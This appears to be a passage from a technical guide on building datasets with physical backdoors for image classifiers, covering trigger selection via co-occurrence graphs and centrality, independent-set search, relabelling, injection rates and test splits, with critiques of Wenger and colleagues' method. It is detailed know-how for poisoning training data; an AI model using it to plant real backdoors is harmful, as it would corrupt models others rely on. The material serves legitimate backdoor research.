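Vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, make different errors depending on the question. *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?* (Xie, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL on COCO. When the smaller version of the model was given all the class names and asked which objects were present, it found 95 percent of the labelled objects, but only 66 percent of the objects it reported matched the human labels. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each class raised the share of matches to 76 percent, but it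 lowered the share of labelled objects found to 92 percent and took about 14 times as much computation. Some of the apparent false positives may be real objects that COCO's annotators missed.

Errors from the list question are especially harmful here. When an object is hard to see, the model tends to guess based on which objects usually appear together. In one street scene, it listed a bus that was not there. It might similarly add a pencil to a picture of a notebook, which would inflate the count for the kind of pair the method looks for and put trigger-free images into the poisoned part.

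Xie and colleagues got better results by using the list question to propose objects and yes-or-no questions to check them. When they also used clearer class names, 88 percent of the larger version's answers on COCO were correct, and it found 88 percent of the objects in the images. On a harder collection with 251 classes, both figures were about 68 percent.

People can correct many of the remaining errors, though they also make mistakes that models can help them correct. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) showed annotators ImageNet pictures that they had labelled differently from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. In about half of the cases, the annotators adopted the model's label or added it to theirs. For a backdoor set, this joint check is most valuable for the trigger. Once a researcher has chosen one, a model only needs to say whether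 it appears in each candidate image, and a person can look at the images where the model's answer differs from the list.

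## Choosing the trigger and the classes it can poison

Once every image has a list of its objects, a researcher can find triggers by counting. Wenger and colleagues looked for objects that appear with many other classes (coverage), so that one trigger can poison many of them, and that appear often with each class (frequency), so that there are enough poisoned images. The other classes should also rarely appear with one another. The classes that meet these conditions for a given trigger form its poisonable subset.

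The search has six steps:

1. For every pair of classes, count the images that contain both.
2. Build a co-occurrence graph, a network in which each point is a class. Link two classes if they share at least a minimum number of images, which was 15 in the main tests.
3. Give every class a centrality score, which measures how well connected it is, and keep the highest-scoring classes as candidate triggers.
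4. For each candidate, list the classes that have a link to it. If necessary, drop those that appear with it too rarely.
5. Within that list, look for the largest group in which no two classes have a link. This group is the poisonable subset.
6. Discard candidates that have too few classes or images, or that are people or parts of people.

### Counting the pairs

Suppose that a collection has N images and M classes. The object lists form a table Y with one row per image and one column per class, holding a 1 where the class is present and a 0 elsewhere. Multiplying the table by its own transpose, the same table with rows and columns swapped, gives all the counts at once:

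$$C = Y^{\mathsf{T}}Y, \qquad C_{ij} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} Y_{ni}\,Y_{nj}$$

The product inside the sum is 1 only if image n contains both class i and class j, so C_ij is the number of images that show both. Take four images and three classes, in the order pencil, table, notebook. The first image shows a pencil and a table, the second a pencil and a notebook, the third all three, and the fourth only a table:

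$$Y=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&0&1\\1&1&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad Y^{\mathsf{T}}Y=\begin{pmatrix}3&2&2\\2&3&1\\2&1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Pencil and table appear together in two images, and table and notebook in one. The diagonal holds the total number of images containing each class, such as three for pencil. Setting the diagonal to zero gives the co-occurrence matrix, in which no class is linked to itself. The totals are worth saving first because the later filters use them.

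Wenger and colleagues' pseudocode loops over pairs of classes but not over images, so the matrix product is safer to copy.

The graph's matrix A has A_ij = C_ij where the count is at least 15, and 0 otherwise. Wenger and colleagues use this threshold to exclude triggers that have only weak ties to many classes, and to keep the search for a poisonable subset from getting stuck on too many links. It probably also removes some links that exist only because of annotation errors.

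The counts are not adjusted for how common each class is. This doesn't matter here, because a photograph that shows a pencil and a table by coincidence is still usable. The adjustment would matter in a study of which objects belong together, which would need to test whether a pair appears more often than chance predicts.

### Four ways to score a candidate

In an invented collection with six classes, jeans appear with a guitar in 120 images, a motorcycle in 90, a skateboard in 150, a scarf in 80 and a microphone in 60. A guitar and a microphone appear together in 70 images, and a scarf and a skateboard in 8. The threshold of 15 removes the link between scarf and skateboard, which leaves six links.

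Wenger and colleagues used four standard measures of centrality. The scores for this graph are:

| Class | Degree | Weighted degree | Betweenness | Closeness | Eigenvector (jeans = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeans | 5 | 500 | 9 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Guitar | 2 | 190 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.66 |
| Microphone | 2 | 130 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.66 |
| Skateboard | 1 | 150 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Motorcycle | 1 | 90 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
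| Scarf | 1 | 80 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.40 |

Jeans rank first on every measure because the example is built around them. In a real graph, the rankings differ between measures because each one is based on something different.

**Degree** is the number of links a class has. The weighted version adds up the counts on those links:

$$s_i = \sum_j A_{ij}$$

The weighted degree of jeans is 120 + 90 + 150 + 80 + 60 = 500. Plain degree measures only coverage. Wenger and colleagues say that the weighted measures trade off coverage and frequency, but a class can have a high weighted degree despite poor coverage. For example, a class that appears 500 times with only one other class has the same weighted degree as jeans.

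Opsahl, Agneessens and Skvoretz (2010), in *Node Centrality in Weighted Networks*, make this criticism of weighted measures in general. They propose combining the number of links k with the sum of the weights s as

$$k^{\,1-\alpha}\, s^{\,\alpha}$$

where the user chooses α. With α = 0.5, jeans score √(5 × 500) = 50, and the class with a single link scores √(1 × 500), or about 22.

**Betweenness** measures how often a class lies on the shortest path between two others. If σ_jk is the number of shortest paths between classes j and k, and σ_jk(i) is the number of those that pass through class i, then

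$$b_i = \sum_{\substack{j<k\\ j,k\neq i}} \frac{\sigma_{jk}(i)}{\sigma_{jk}}$$

The five classes around jeans form ten pairs. Guitar and microphone are linked directly, but the only shortest path between each of the other nine pairs runs through jeans, so jeans scores 9. It would have scored 8 if the weak link between scarf and skateboard had been kept. NetworkX, a widely used Python library for analysing graphs, divides by the number of possible pairs by default and would return 0.9. Some formulas count each pair in both directions and give 18, but neither the scaling nor the double counting changes the ranking.

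Of the four measures, betweenness best fits what a backdoor set needs. It rises when the classes linked to a trigger are not linked to one another, which lets them go into the same poisonable subset. If all five classes in the example were linked to each other, jeans would have a betweenness of 0 and could poison only one of them. Betweenness also gave the most consistent results across the two collections when Wenger and colleagues trained models.

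A class can still have high betweenness and be a poor trigger. Suppose two groups of 50 classes are connected only through one extra class, which has a single link into each group. The shortest paths between all 2,500 pairs that span the two groups run through that class, so its betweenness is very high, but as a trigger it could poison at most the two classes it links to.

**Closeness** is high when a class can reach all the others in few steps:

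$$\text{closeness}_i = \frac{1}{\sum_j d(i,j)}$$

Here d(i, j) is the length of the shortest path between classes i and j. Jeans are one step from each of the other five classes, which gives 1/5. A scarf is one step from jeans and two from each of the other four classes, which gives 1/9.

The formula needs a rule for classes with no path between them. Suppose the collection also contained anchors and buoys, which share 20 images with each other and none with anything else. If the sum skips unreachable classes, an anchor has a closeness of 1/1, five times the score of jeans. Treating unreachable classes as infinitely far away would give every class a score of zero.

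**Eigenvector centrality** gives a class a high score if its neighbours have high scores:

$$x_i = \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_j A_{ij}\,x_j$$

The constant λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, about 2.51 in the example if every link counts as 1. The definition is circular, but the scores are easy to compute. The usual method is to give every class a score of 1, replace each score with the sum of its neighbours' scores, rescale all the scores, and repeat the last two steps until the scores stop changing.

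The eigenvector score partly rewards links between classes, which can reduce the number of classes a trigger can poison. Guitar and microphone score higher than skateboard because they are linked to each other, but that link also means they can't be in the same poisonable subset. A trigger whose neighbouring classes are tightly linked to each other can therefore have a high score and very few usable classes.

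### When a higher count means a longer path

Weighted betweenness and weighted closeness both need a length for each link. Wenger and colleagues define the weighted distance between two classes as the sum of the link weights along the path, where each weight is a co-occurrence count. Taken literally, this definition places classes that often appear together far apart. In the example, jeans would be 150 units from skateboards and only 60 from microphones, although jeans appear with skateboards two and a half times as often as with microphones.

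More photographs would then make a trigger look worse. If the number of images with jeans and a skateboard rose from 150 to 300, the total distance from jeans would rise from 500 to 650, and the closeness of jeans would fall from 1/500 to 1/650.

Betweenness can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose jeans and guitars shared 140 images instead of 120. The direct link would be 140 long, and the detour through microphone would be 60 + 70 = 130. The shortest path from jeans to guitar would run through microphone, as would the shortest paths to guitar from motorcycle, skateboard and scarf. Microphone's betweenness would rise from 0 to 4 because jeans and guitars appeared together more often.

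Standard software does not prevent this error. The NetworkX documentation warns that its betweenness function treats weights as distances, so passing in raw counts reverses the result. The simplest correction is to set each link's length to 1 divided by its count. Jeans are then 1/150 from skateboards and 1/60 from microphones, and classes that share more photographs are closer together.

It is unclear from the published results whether Wenger and colleagues made this correction. For ImageNet, they list 14 usable triggers found with plain closeness and only three with weighted closeness, a drop that reversed distances might cause. For Open Images, both versions found the same two triggers. Anyone using either of these weighted rankings should check how their released code sets the lengths. The problem doesn't affect weighted degree or weighted eigenvector centrality, which treat a higher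 count as a stronger tie.

### Why overlapping classes confuse a model

Guitar and microphone both appear often enough with jeans to be poisoned, but putting both in the training set causes trouble. Suppose that the collection has 620 images of guitars, 120 of which also show jeans and carry the target label, "horse". A microphone appears in 70 of the 620, and 45 of those 70 also show jeans. The guitar images then divide like this:

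| Guitar images | With jeans: label "horse" | Without jeans: label "guitar" | Share labelled "horse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a microphone | 45 | 25 | 64% |
| Without a microphone | 75 | 475 | 14% |

A microphone beside a guitar now fairly reliably predicts the label "horse". Jeans, the intended trigger, may be small, cropped or in shadow in found photographs, so a model can lower its loss by also giving some weight to the microphone. This creates an unplanned second trigger, which may cause the model to misclassify clean pictures of guitars and microphones as "horse". It also weakens the association between jeans and the target label.

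Overlap between classes also makes the labels of clean images inconsistent. Each training image has only one label, so a photograph of a guitar and a microphone without jeans might be labelled "guitar", while a very similar one is labelled "microphone". A model can't learn which label to give because both are correct.

Choosing classes that form an independent set, meaning a set of points in a graph with no links between them, avoids most of this. Here, any two classes in the set share fewer than 15 images, so guitar and microphone cannot both be in it. When Wenger and colleagues skipped this step, their models had clearly lower clean accuracy.

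The method prevents classes from overlapping within images, but it doesn't separate classes that look alike. Beagles and Bernese mountain dogs rarely appear in the same photograph, so both can go into the same poisonable subset, although telling breeds apart is harder than telling a guitar from a motorcycle. A researcher who wants an easy classification task also has to check the list of classes for similar ones.

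### Searching for the largest set

To find the classes that jeans can poison, the search starts with the five classes linked to jeans. Guitar and microphone are the only two of these linked to each other, so the search drops one of them. Four classes remain: motorcycle, skateboard, scarf, and either guitar or microphone.

Guitar and microphone both give four classes, but guitar is the better trigger because it provides 120 poisoned images and microphone only 60. A researcher could build in this preference by searching for the independent set with the most images of the trigger instead of the one with the most classes.

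Checking every possible group of classes is impractical in larger graphs, because n classes form 2ⁿ groups. With 50 classes around a trigger, that is about a million billion. Finding the largest independent set is NP-hard, which means that a method that solved it quickly for every graph would also quickly solve a huge family of other difficult problems. Most experts doubt that such a method exists.

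Wenger and colleagues therefore settled for an approximation, using maximal independent sets instead of maximum ones. An independent set is maximal if no other class can be added to it, and maximum if it is the largest possible. Suppose class A shares images with B, and B with C, but A and C never appear together. The set containing only B is maximal, because A and C are both linked to B, but the maximum set contains A and C.

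Maximal sets are easy to find. The function in NetworkX works like this:

1. Pick a class at random and put it in the set.
2. Cross out that class and every class that has a link to it.
3. Pick at random from the classes that remain, and repeat until none are left.

For A–B–C, the search picks B first one time in three and stops with a single class. Otherwise it finds both A and C. Wenger and colleagues approximated the maximum set by running a maximal-set algorithm several times. That works very well in this small case, because the chance that ten runs all start with B is (1/3)¹⁰, or about 1 in 59,000.

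Repetition helps less when there are many such choices. If the graph consisted of 20 separate rows of three classes, the best set would have 40 classes. To find it, a single run would have to avoid the middle class in all 20 rows, which has a probability of (2/3)²⁰, or about 1 in 3,300. Even 1,000 runs would have about a 26 percent chance of finding the best set. An average run would find about 33 classes, which is still plenty for a training set of ten classes.

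NetworkX also has a function that approximates the maximum set directly, but in the worst case the set it finds may be smaller than the best one by a factor that grows with n/(log n)², where n is the number of nodes in the graph. An exact solver may also finish in a reasonable time on many graphs of this size, since NP-hardness describes the worst cases. The choice of method matters most for a trigger that falls just short of the number of classes it needs.

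Because the picks are random, two runs can give the same trigger different classes, so anyone who wants others to be able to rebuild a set should record the random seed or publish the list of classes.

### Two meanings of "trig"

Wenger and colleagues describe the published method's "trig" parameter in two different ways. In the step-by-step version, it is the number of images that a class must share with the trigger to stay on the list. In the account of the experiments, it is the maximum number of images that two classes in the poisonable subset may share. They set it to −1 for the experiments, which they say allows any number.

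The two definitions can give different results. If a class must appear with jeans in more than 70 images, microphone does not qualify, and the remaining four classes have no links to one another. If instead two classes may share up to 70 images, guitar and microphone can both stay, so the set has five classes.

The value −1 fits the first definition better. Every count is greater than −1, so the rule would exclude no class, and the minimum of 15 images would still apply because it decides which links exist. Under the second definition, allowing any amount of overlap between classes would undo the independent-set step. The main experiments therefore probably use the first definition. However, Wenger and colleagues also say that a higher value of trig makes larger independent sets possible because it removes links between classes. This is true of a limit on overlap, but a stricter minimum for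 the trigger would only shorten the list.

The pseudocode is also confusing, because it passes the independent-set step only the links between the trigger and its neighbours. A literal copy would miss the link between guitar and microphone and keep both. The written explanation makes clear that the step should use all the links among the trigger's neighbours.

A new implementation is clearer with separate settings for the minimum overlap with the trigger and the maximum overlap allowed between classes. Raising the minimum guarantees more poisoned images but leaves fewer classes. More classes remain if they are allowed to overlap more, but then more of the images will show two classes at once. Such images are why clean accuracy fell steadily when Wenger and colleagues, using jeans as the trigger in ImageNet, raised the threshold for links in steps from 20.

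### The filters

A large independent set is not enough if the classes have too few images. Wenger and colleagues require at least five classes, each with at least 200 clean and 50 poisoned images, and the totals on the original diagonal of the matrix make it easy to check a candidate against these minimums. If the collection has 620 images of guitars and 120 of them show jeans, the other 500 could be clean images, so guitar passes. If motorcycles appeared in only 250 images, 90 of them with jeans, only 160 could be clean, so motorcycle would fail. The invented jeans set fails in any case because it has only four classes.

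Poisoning requires at least 50 images, but a link requires only 15. A class can therefore rank as highly central because it has many links of 15 to 49 images, none of which can provide enough poison. For an unweighted ranking, it may be better to count only links of at least 50 images when scoring triggers, and to keep the lower threshold for checking overlap between classes.

Wenger and colleagues removed human-related triggers, such as "man" and "human hand", because these could set off the backdoor by accident. Dao and colleagues limited their trigger to a single class out of a similar concern. If a wearable trigger works on every class, people who happen to be wearing it might set off the backdoor and report the fault.

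This concern also applies to some triggers that passed the filter, such as jeans, glasses and dresses. These are not parts of the body, but people wear them in many photographs. They are still useful for studying whether a model can learn a varied, everyday trigger, though they are less convincing as examples of a backdoor that stays hidden in ordinary use.

### The triggers and classes found

The six sets that Wenger and colleagues used for most of their tests all came from the betweenness ranking:

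| Collection | Trigger | Classes | What the trigger can poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Jeans | 10 | Three dog breeds, mopeds, carousels, clogs, gas masks, photocopiers, manhole covers, horizontal bars |
| ImageNet | Chain-link fence | 10 | Eight kinds of wild animal, including tigers and toucans; baseball players; pickup trucks |
| ImageNet | Doormat | 9 | Seven dog breeds, guinea pigs, loafers |
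| Open Images | Wheel | 10 | Aeroplanes, trains, tanks, ambulances, limousines, wheelchairs, skateboards, mirrors, number plates, waste containers |
| Open Images | Jeans | 8 | Horses, balloons, guitars, scarves, umbrellas, motorcycles, skateboards, high heels |
| Open Images | Chair | 10 | Tents, lamps, books, shirts, stairs, benches, stools, loveseats, swimming pools, Christmas trees |

Wenger and colleagues describe these as sets of ten classes, although two of the lists are shorter. Most of the pairings are easy to explain. For example, zoo animals live behind fences, and people photograph their dogs at the front door. Some are awkward in ways that co-occurrence counts don't show. Benches, stools and loveseats look a lot like chairs, so a model that learns "chair" as the trigger has to tell a chair beside a stool from a stool alone.

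The full lists show how much the choice of centrality matters. These are the numbers of triggers that passed the filters, by measure:

| Measure | ImageNet, plain | ImageNet, weighted | Open Images, plain | Open Images, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 13 | 15 | 9 | 8 |
| Betweenness | 15 | 13 | 4 | 6 |
| Closeness | 14 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Eigenvector | 12 | 13 | 9 | 6 |

For ImageNet, the lists overlap heavily. Jeans, plastic bags, crates and doormats appear in seven of the eight lists, all but the one for weighted closeness. For Open Images, plain degree finds all nine triggers that any measure finds. The lists are supposed to include every candidate with at least five classes, but they omit chain-link fence, even though it is one of the six main triggers. Wenger and colleagues don't explain this.

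The paper's method uses the centrality score only to choose which triggers to examine, not to choose the classes for a given trigger. The paper reports that the classes in the sets vary between measures, and concludes that each measure captures a different structure in the collection. But if the same trigger gets different classes under two measures, the random search for independent sets is the more likely cause.

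A researcher may not need the ranking. Neither collection has more than 1,000 classes, so running the later steps on every class should be quick on an ordinary computer. This would also find triggers that the ranking misses. Ranking by centrality would save more time in a collection with many thousands of classes.

The search can also start from a chosen trigger or class. Wenger and colleagues point out that a researcher who wants a plant as the trigger can look only at the classes it can poison. A researcher who wants to poison a particular class can look for the poisonable subsets that contain it.

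The more classes each trigger must be able to poison, the fewer triggers qualify. When the requirement is ten classes, all the measures except closeness find roughly similar numbers of triggers.

The lists also contain triggers that are hardly objects. Velvet is a material, and "website" in ImageNet means a picture of a web page. Wenger and colleagues suggest that "website" appears with many animals because the collection includes animal pictures taken from websites. The trigger would then be the text and layout around a photograph. Nobody could place that next to a real animal, so a training set built with it doesn't contain a physical trigger, though it may be useful for other experiments.

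To see whether two objects together could serve as a trigger, Wenger and colleagues counted the classes shared by each pair of 25 candidate triggers. They report that 88 percent of 625 combinations shared more than 30 classes, and that chain-link fence and website shared the most, with 111. But 25 triggers form only 300 different pairs; 625 is 25 × 25, which counts every pair twice and pairs each trigger with itself. They also attribute the result to Open Images, although chain-link fence and website come from their ImageNet results.

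A more serious problem is that two triggers can each appear with the same class even if no image contains all three objects. ImageNet may have many pictures of tigers behind fences and many of tigers on web pages, but none that shows a tiger, a fence and a web page together. The co-occurrence matrix does not record how many images contain both triggers and the class, so a researcher would have to count them to find usable pairs of triggers.

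## Dividing, relabelling and checking the images

After choosing a trigger and its classes, a researcher puts each photograph of those classes in the clean part of the set, puts it in the poisoned part, or leaves it out. Wenger and colleagues describe this division briefly and leave several decisions to whoever builds the set, so two people following the same paper could build quite different sets from the same images.

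### One label for each image

Take the Open Images set with jeans as the trigger, and suppose that the target label is "horse". These rules cover the main cases:

| What the photograph shows | Where it goes | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A guitar, no jeans | Clean part | "guitar" |
| A guitar and jeans | Poisoned part | "horse" |
| A horse, no jeans | Clean part | "horse" |
| A horse and jeans | Left out | None |
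| A guitar and a scarf, with or without jeans | Left out | None |

Wenger and colleagues specify only how to label images with and without the trigger, and that each image has a single label, for the class that the graph search identified. This doesn't settle how to label a photograph containing both a guitar and a scarf, because the search may have identified both classes.

Such photographs are uncommon in an independent set, but they exist. With a threshold of 15, two classes can share up to 14 images without a link. Ten classes form 45 pairs, so there could be as many as 45 × 14 = 630 of these images. A script that collects images one class at a time would copy the same file into two folders, giving a clean image two different labels. The simplest solution is to leave these images out. This could remove up to 9 × 14 = 126 images from one class, so the researcher should check the minimum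 numbers again afterwards.

Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, think that researchers could remove images with several classes from the training set, but probably not from the standard ImageNet test set, because it would lose so many images. Someone building a backdoor set doesn't need scores comparable with those on the standard test, so they can remove these images from both the training and test files.

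Some ImageNet classes also duplicate each other. Kisel and colleagues found that "sunglasses" and "sunglass" both contain pictures of sunglasses, although the second was supposed to mean a lens for lighting fires. If sunglasses were the trigger, a photograph labelled only "sunglass" would go into the clean part even though it shows the trigger. Merging such classes before dividing the images prevents this.

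### Where the target label comes from

Wenger and colleagues trained each model three times with different target labels and averaged the results. They don't list these labels or say whether they came from the set's own classes, and the details they do give conflict. Their models have as many outputs as the set has classes, which suggests that the target is one of those classes. But they also write that every class is poisoned and that the target label always differs from the true one, which can't both be true for the target class itself. Their comparison models without a backdoor gave the target label to 0 percent of the trigger images, though they mislabelled about a fifth of the clean images. If the target was one of the ordinary classes, these models should have given that label to a few trigger images by mistake.

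A target class with its own clean images is better than one without. If jeans are the trigger and "horse" is the target, but the set has no clean pictures of horses, every training image labelled "horse" shows jeans, and the model can learn jeans as just one more class. If the model also has to recognise real horses, the label has two unrelated meanings, as in the usual definition of a backdoor. The trigger's own class can't be the target, because "jeans" is a correct label for a photograph of a guitar and jeans.

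When the target is one of ten classes, only the other nine can supply poisoned images. Taking 50 from each gives an injection rate of 450/2,450, or about 0.184. Wenger and colleagues don't explain why they use a rate of 0.185 in one group of experiments, but this calculation may be the reason.

The target label also becomes much more common than the others. In this example, 650 of the 2,450 training images are labelled "horse", while each other class has 200. A model might therefore label too many images without jeans as "horse", so it is worth counting how many clean test images it gives that label.

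Some targets are probably easier than others. In the doormat set, a model may confuse a golden retriever with a beagle more readily than with a loafer. In their 2020 face experiments, Wenger and colleagues used each of the ten people as the target in turn and reported the average and standard deviation. Testing only three targets gives a much rougher estimate of the variation.

### How many poisoned images the set needs

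For C clean images and an injection rate of ρ, the number of poisoned images is

$$P = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,C$$

At a rate of 0.20, the number of poisoned images (P) is a quarter of the number of clean images (C). For example, ten classes with 200 clean and 50 poisoned images each give 500 poisoned images out of 2,500, a rate of 0.20. Setting P to 20 percent of C is an easy mistake, which here gives 400 poisoned images and a rate of only 0.167.

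Most of Wenger and colleagues' experiments use at least 250 clean images per class. Ten classes then need 625 poisoned images, or 62.5 per class, so a class that has only the required minimum of 50 falls short. The numbers per class at other rates are:

| Injection rate | Poisoned images per class with 200 clean | With 250 clean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11 | 13 |
| 0.10 | 22 | 28 |
| 0.20 | 50 | 63 |
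| 0.25 | 67 | 83 |
| 0.30 | 86 | 107 |

These numbers don't depend on how many classes there are, provided that each class contributes equally, but the total does. With 250 clean images per class, the Open Images jeans set would need 500 poisoned images instead of 625 because it has only eight classes.

The class with the fewest images containing the trigger limits the size of a balanced poisoned set. With jeans as the trigger in Open Images, Wenger and colleagues report 81, 100, 111, 149 and 268 images for five of the classes. If every class contributes equally, each can contribute at most 81 poisoned images, and with 200 clean images per class the highest possible poisoning rate is 81/281, or about 0.29. But they tested this trigger at a rate of 0.30. They probably used fewer clean images or took more poisoned images from the classes that had more, but they don't specify which.

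Taking more images from the common pairings is a reasonable way to reach a higher rate, but the trigger then appears mostly beside a few kinds of object, and the model may respond to it less reliably beside the others. Reporting trigger accuracy for each class would show this.

### Images to hold back for testing

A full test needs three groups of images that the model has not seen in training:

- Clean images with their true labels, to measure clean accuracy.
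- Images with the trigger and the target label, to measure trigger accuracy. This group should leave out the target class.
- The same trigger images with their true labels, to test a comparison model that has no backdoor.

In 2020, Wenger and colleagues trained comparison models on the clean part alone, keeping all other settings the same. If such a model recognises only half of the guitars beside jeans, the guitars may be small or partly hidden, and a backdoored model could get them wrong for the same reason. If the comparison model already labels 10 percent of these guitars "horse", a backdoored model's trigger accuracy probably includes some mistakes unrelated to the backdoor.

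A stricter comparison is a model trained on all 2,500 images with their true labels, because its training set differs from the backdoored model's only in the labels. This requires the builder to keep the true label of every poisoned image in a separate column instead of overwriting it.

Wenger and colleagues don't report how many images they held back. A class with the minimum of 200 clean and 50 trigger images must supply both the training and test sets. Using 80 percent for training gives 160 clean and 40 poisoned images, which keeps the poisoning rate at 0.20, and leaves 40 clean and 10 trigger images for testing. Ten trigger images are too few to support a conclusion about a single class, but ten classes would together provide 100, or 90 without the target class. If a model gives the target label to 70 of 100 trigger images, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is about 9 percentage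 points.

ImageNet's validation set could supply more clean test images, but few that contain the trigger. If 50 of a class's roughly 1,300 training images show the trigger, only about two of its 50 validation images are likely to. The validation images also differ from the training images. Kisel and colleagues found that all the validation images of "canoe" show kayaks, and that 34 of the 50 for "planetarium" show the same building in Buenos Aires. Taking the clean and trigger test images from the same source is therefore safer.

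### Near-duplicates and other leaks

A random split can put one of two almost identical photographs in the training set and the other in the test set. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) describes near-duplicates in ImageNet, including cropped copies and different pictures from the same photo shoot. For one validation image of a loudspeaker, eight of the ten most similar training images show the same equipment, and some of the copies have labels such as "CD player".

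Near-duplicates shared between training and test images are common enough to affect a small test set. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) reports near-duplicates in the training files for 3.3 percent of the test images in CIFAR-10 and 10 percent in CIFAR-100, a similar collection with more classes. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025) reports identical or nearly identical training images for about 3.4 percent of ImageNet's validation images and 1.4 percent of those in Open Images.

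Ramos and colleagues also found that ResNet-50, a standard classifier, correctly labelled 96 percent of validation images that had a copy or near-copy with the same label in the training files, compared with 80 percent of a random sample. In a backdoor set, a test image with the trigger may have a near-copy among the poisoned training images. The model can then give the target label because it has memorized the photograph, which raises trigger accuracy even if the model has not learned the trigger.

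Cropped copies can cause the opposite problem. If a photograph of a guitarist in jeans is in the poisoned part and a crop showing only the guitar is in the clean part, two very similar pictures have different labels.

When the copies had different labels, ResNet-50 was right only 31 percent of the time. Ramos and colleagues attribute this to memorisation, but many of these photographs were probably already ambiguous. Kisel and colleagues found 797 validation images with exact copies in the training set under a different label. Their accuracy figures imply that OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures to written class names without training on ImageNet's labels, was right on about 44 percent of these images, compared with 85 percent overall. EfficientNetV2, which did train on the labels, was right on about 27 percent. The images were hard even for OpenCLIP, and the conflicting labels probably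 made them harder for EfficientNetV2.

Ramos and colleagues looked for copies by using an image model to turn each picture into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. They treated pairs with a similarity of at least 0.98 as identical and those from 0.95 to 0.98 as nearly identical. These thresholds avoid false alarms but miss many altered copies. In a test with cropped, rotated and recoloured pictures, the 0.95 threshold caught only 16 percent. Backdoor sets are small (3,000 images form only about 4.5 million pairs), so the builder can use a lower threshold and check the matches by eye. The builder can then keep one picture from each group of near-duplicates or put the whole group on the same side of the split.

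Pre-training can also leak test images into training. Wenger and colleagues started from networks already trained on all of ImageNet. The object lists they used for ImageNet cover its training images, so their ImageNet test images probably came from the training set too. If so, the starting network had already been trained on every test image with its original label. This could raise clean accuracy and might make the backdoor look weaker than it would on new photographs. Starting from a network trained on another collection would avoid most of the problem. The Open Images results are less exposed to it, although Ramos and colleagues found copies of some Open Images test pictures in ImageNet's training set.

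### Adding classes without poison

A realistic classifier may have to recognise many classes that rarely appear with the trigger. Wenger and colleagues tried two ways of adding such classes:

1. They poisoned five classes from an independent set and used only clean images for five others from the same set. Overlaps are already rare there, but the size of the set limits how many classes this can add.
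2. They chose classes at random from the rest of the collection and removed images in which a new object appeared with an object from one of the poisoned classes. They added five or ten classes this way, for up to 20 in total.

For the random classes, they give no rule for images that contain the trigger. If "microphone" is one of the new classes, and photographs of singers in jeans stay in the training set with that label, the model learns to ignore jeans beside a microphone. The backdoor then works only on the poisoned classes, a design that Reese and colleagues deliberately chose for some of their models. If the builder removes these photographs, the model isn't trained on how to classify them, and the backdoor may also work on the new class. Both designs are useful, and testing the model on a few held-back photographs of microphones with jeans would show which behaviour it has learned.

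Adding clean images also lowers the injection rate. Adding ten classes of 200 clean images each to a set with 2,000 clean and 500 poisoned images reduces the rate from 0.20 to 500/4,500, or 0.11. Restoring the rate to 0.20 would require another 500 poisoned images.

Wenger and colleagues give the rate for these experiments as 0.185, which probably describes the set before they added ten classes. With 20 classes of 200 clean images each, that rate would require about 91 poisoned images from each of ten classes, but the rarest jeans pairing in Open Images has only 81. If 0.185 is the earlier rate, adding the classes would have lowered it to about 0.10, which may partly explain why both accuracies fell slightly.

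### Using two triggers together

A backdoor can also depend on two objects at once, such as jeans and sunglasses. The number of images available as poison, those that show class i with both triggers, a and b, is

$$T_{abi} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} Y_{na}\,Y_{nb}\,Y_{ni}$$

Here Y is the table of object lists. Suppose a collection has 620 images of guitars, of which 120 show jeans and 60 show sunglasses. Between 0 and 60 images could show a guitar, jeans and sunglasses together. If jeans and sunglasses appeared independently in the guitar images, about 120 × 60/620 ≈ 12 would show both, far below the minimum of 50. The real number may be higher because people wear both.

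Guitar images that show only jeans or only sunglasses have to stay in the training set with the label "guitar", because otherwise the model could learn to respond to either object alone. The test images need the same four groups: neither trigger, each trigger alone, and both together.

The double counting in Wenger and colleagues' 625 combinations of triggers hardly affects their result. When each of the 300 distinct pairs is counted once, between 88 and 92 percent share more than 30 classes, compared with the published 88 percent. A bigger weakness is that the count required only 40 images of each class with the trigger, so some shared classes might not have enough poisoned images for even one trigger.

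### Licences and missing files

Wenger and colleagues list a BSD licence for ImageNet and an Apache licence for Open Images. Both are common software licences, but the pictures are under different terms. Google uses the Apache licence for the Open Images repository and a Creative Commons licence, CC BY 4.0, for the annotations. It lists the photographs as CC BY 2.0 but tells users to check the licence of each one. ImageNet's terms allow only non-commercial research and education, and according to its download page, ImageNet doesn't own the copyright in the images.

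Sharing a list of image identifiers and labels avoids redistributing the photographs. The download page for Open Images' *Subset with Bounding Boxes (600 classes)* has a script that fetches images from such a list.

Deleted pictures can't be recovered from a list, though. Wenger and colleagues note that about 20,000 of the 1.7 million Open Images pictures (1.2 percent) are no longer available. If the losses are random, a class with exactly 50 poisoned images has about a 45 percent chance of having lost at least one.

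### Checklist for a set from someone else

- Check the licences for the images and the annotations separately, and find out whether you may pass the pictures on.
- Compare the files with the original list of identifiers. If any are missing, recount each class and recalculate the injection rate.
- Count the classes yourself, and find the trigger and the target label. Check whether the target class has clean images of its own.
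- Make sure that each image has one identifier, a true label, a training label, and a place in either the training or the test files.
- Look at a random sample from both parts. If 60 poisoned images all show the trigger, the share without it is probably below 5 percent.
- Search for near-duplicates between the training and test files, and find out which images the starting network had already seen.
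- Confirm that the trigger test leaves out the target class.
- Look for the rules on images with two chosen classes and on trigger images in unpoisoned classes. If the documentation omits them, check the code. Wenger and colleagues name the script for their comparison of centrality measures on their project page.
- Record the version of the collection, the source of the object lists, all thresholds, the random seeds and every image you remove.

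## Training a model and checking that the set works

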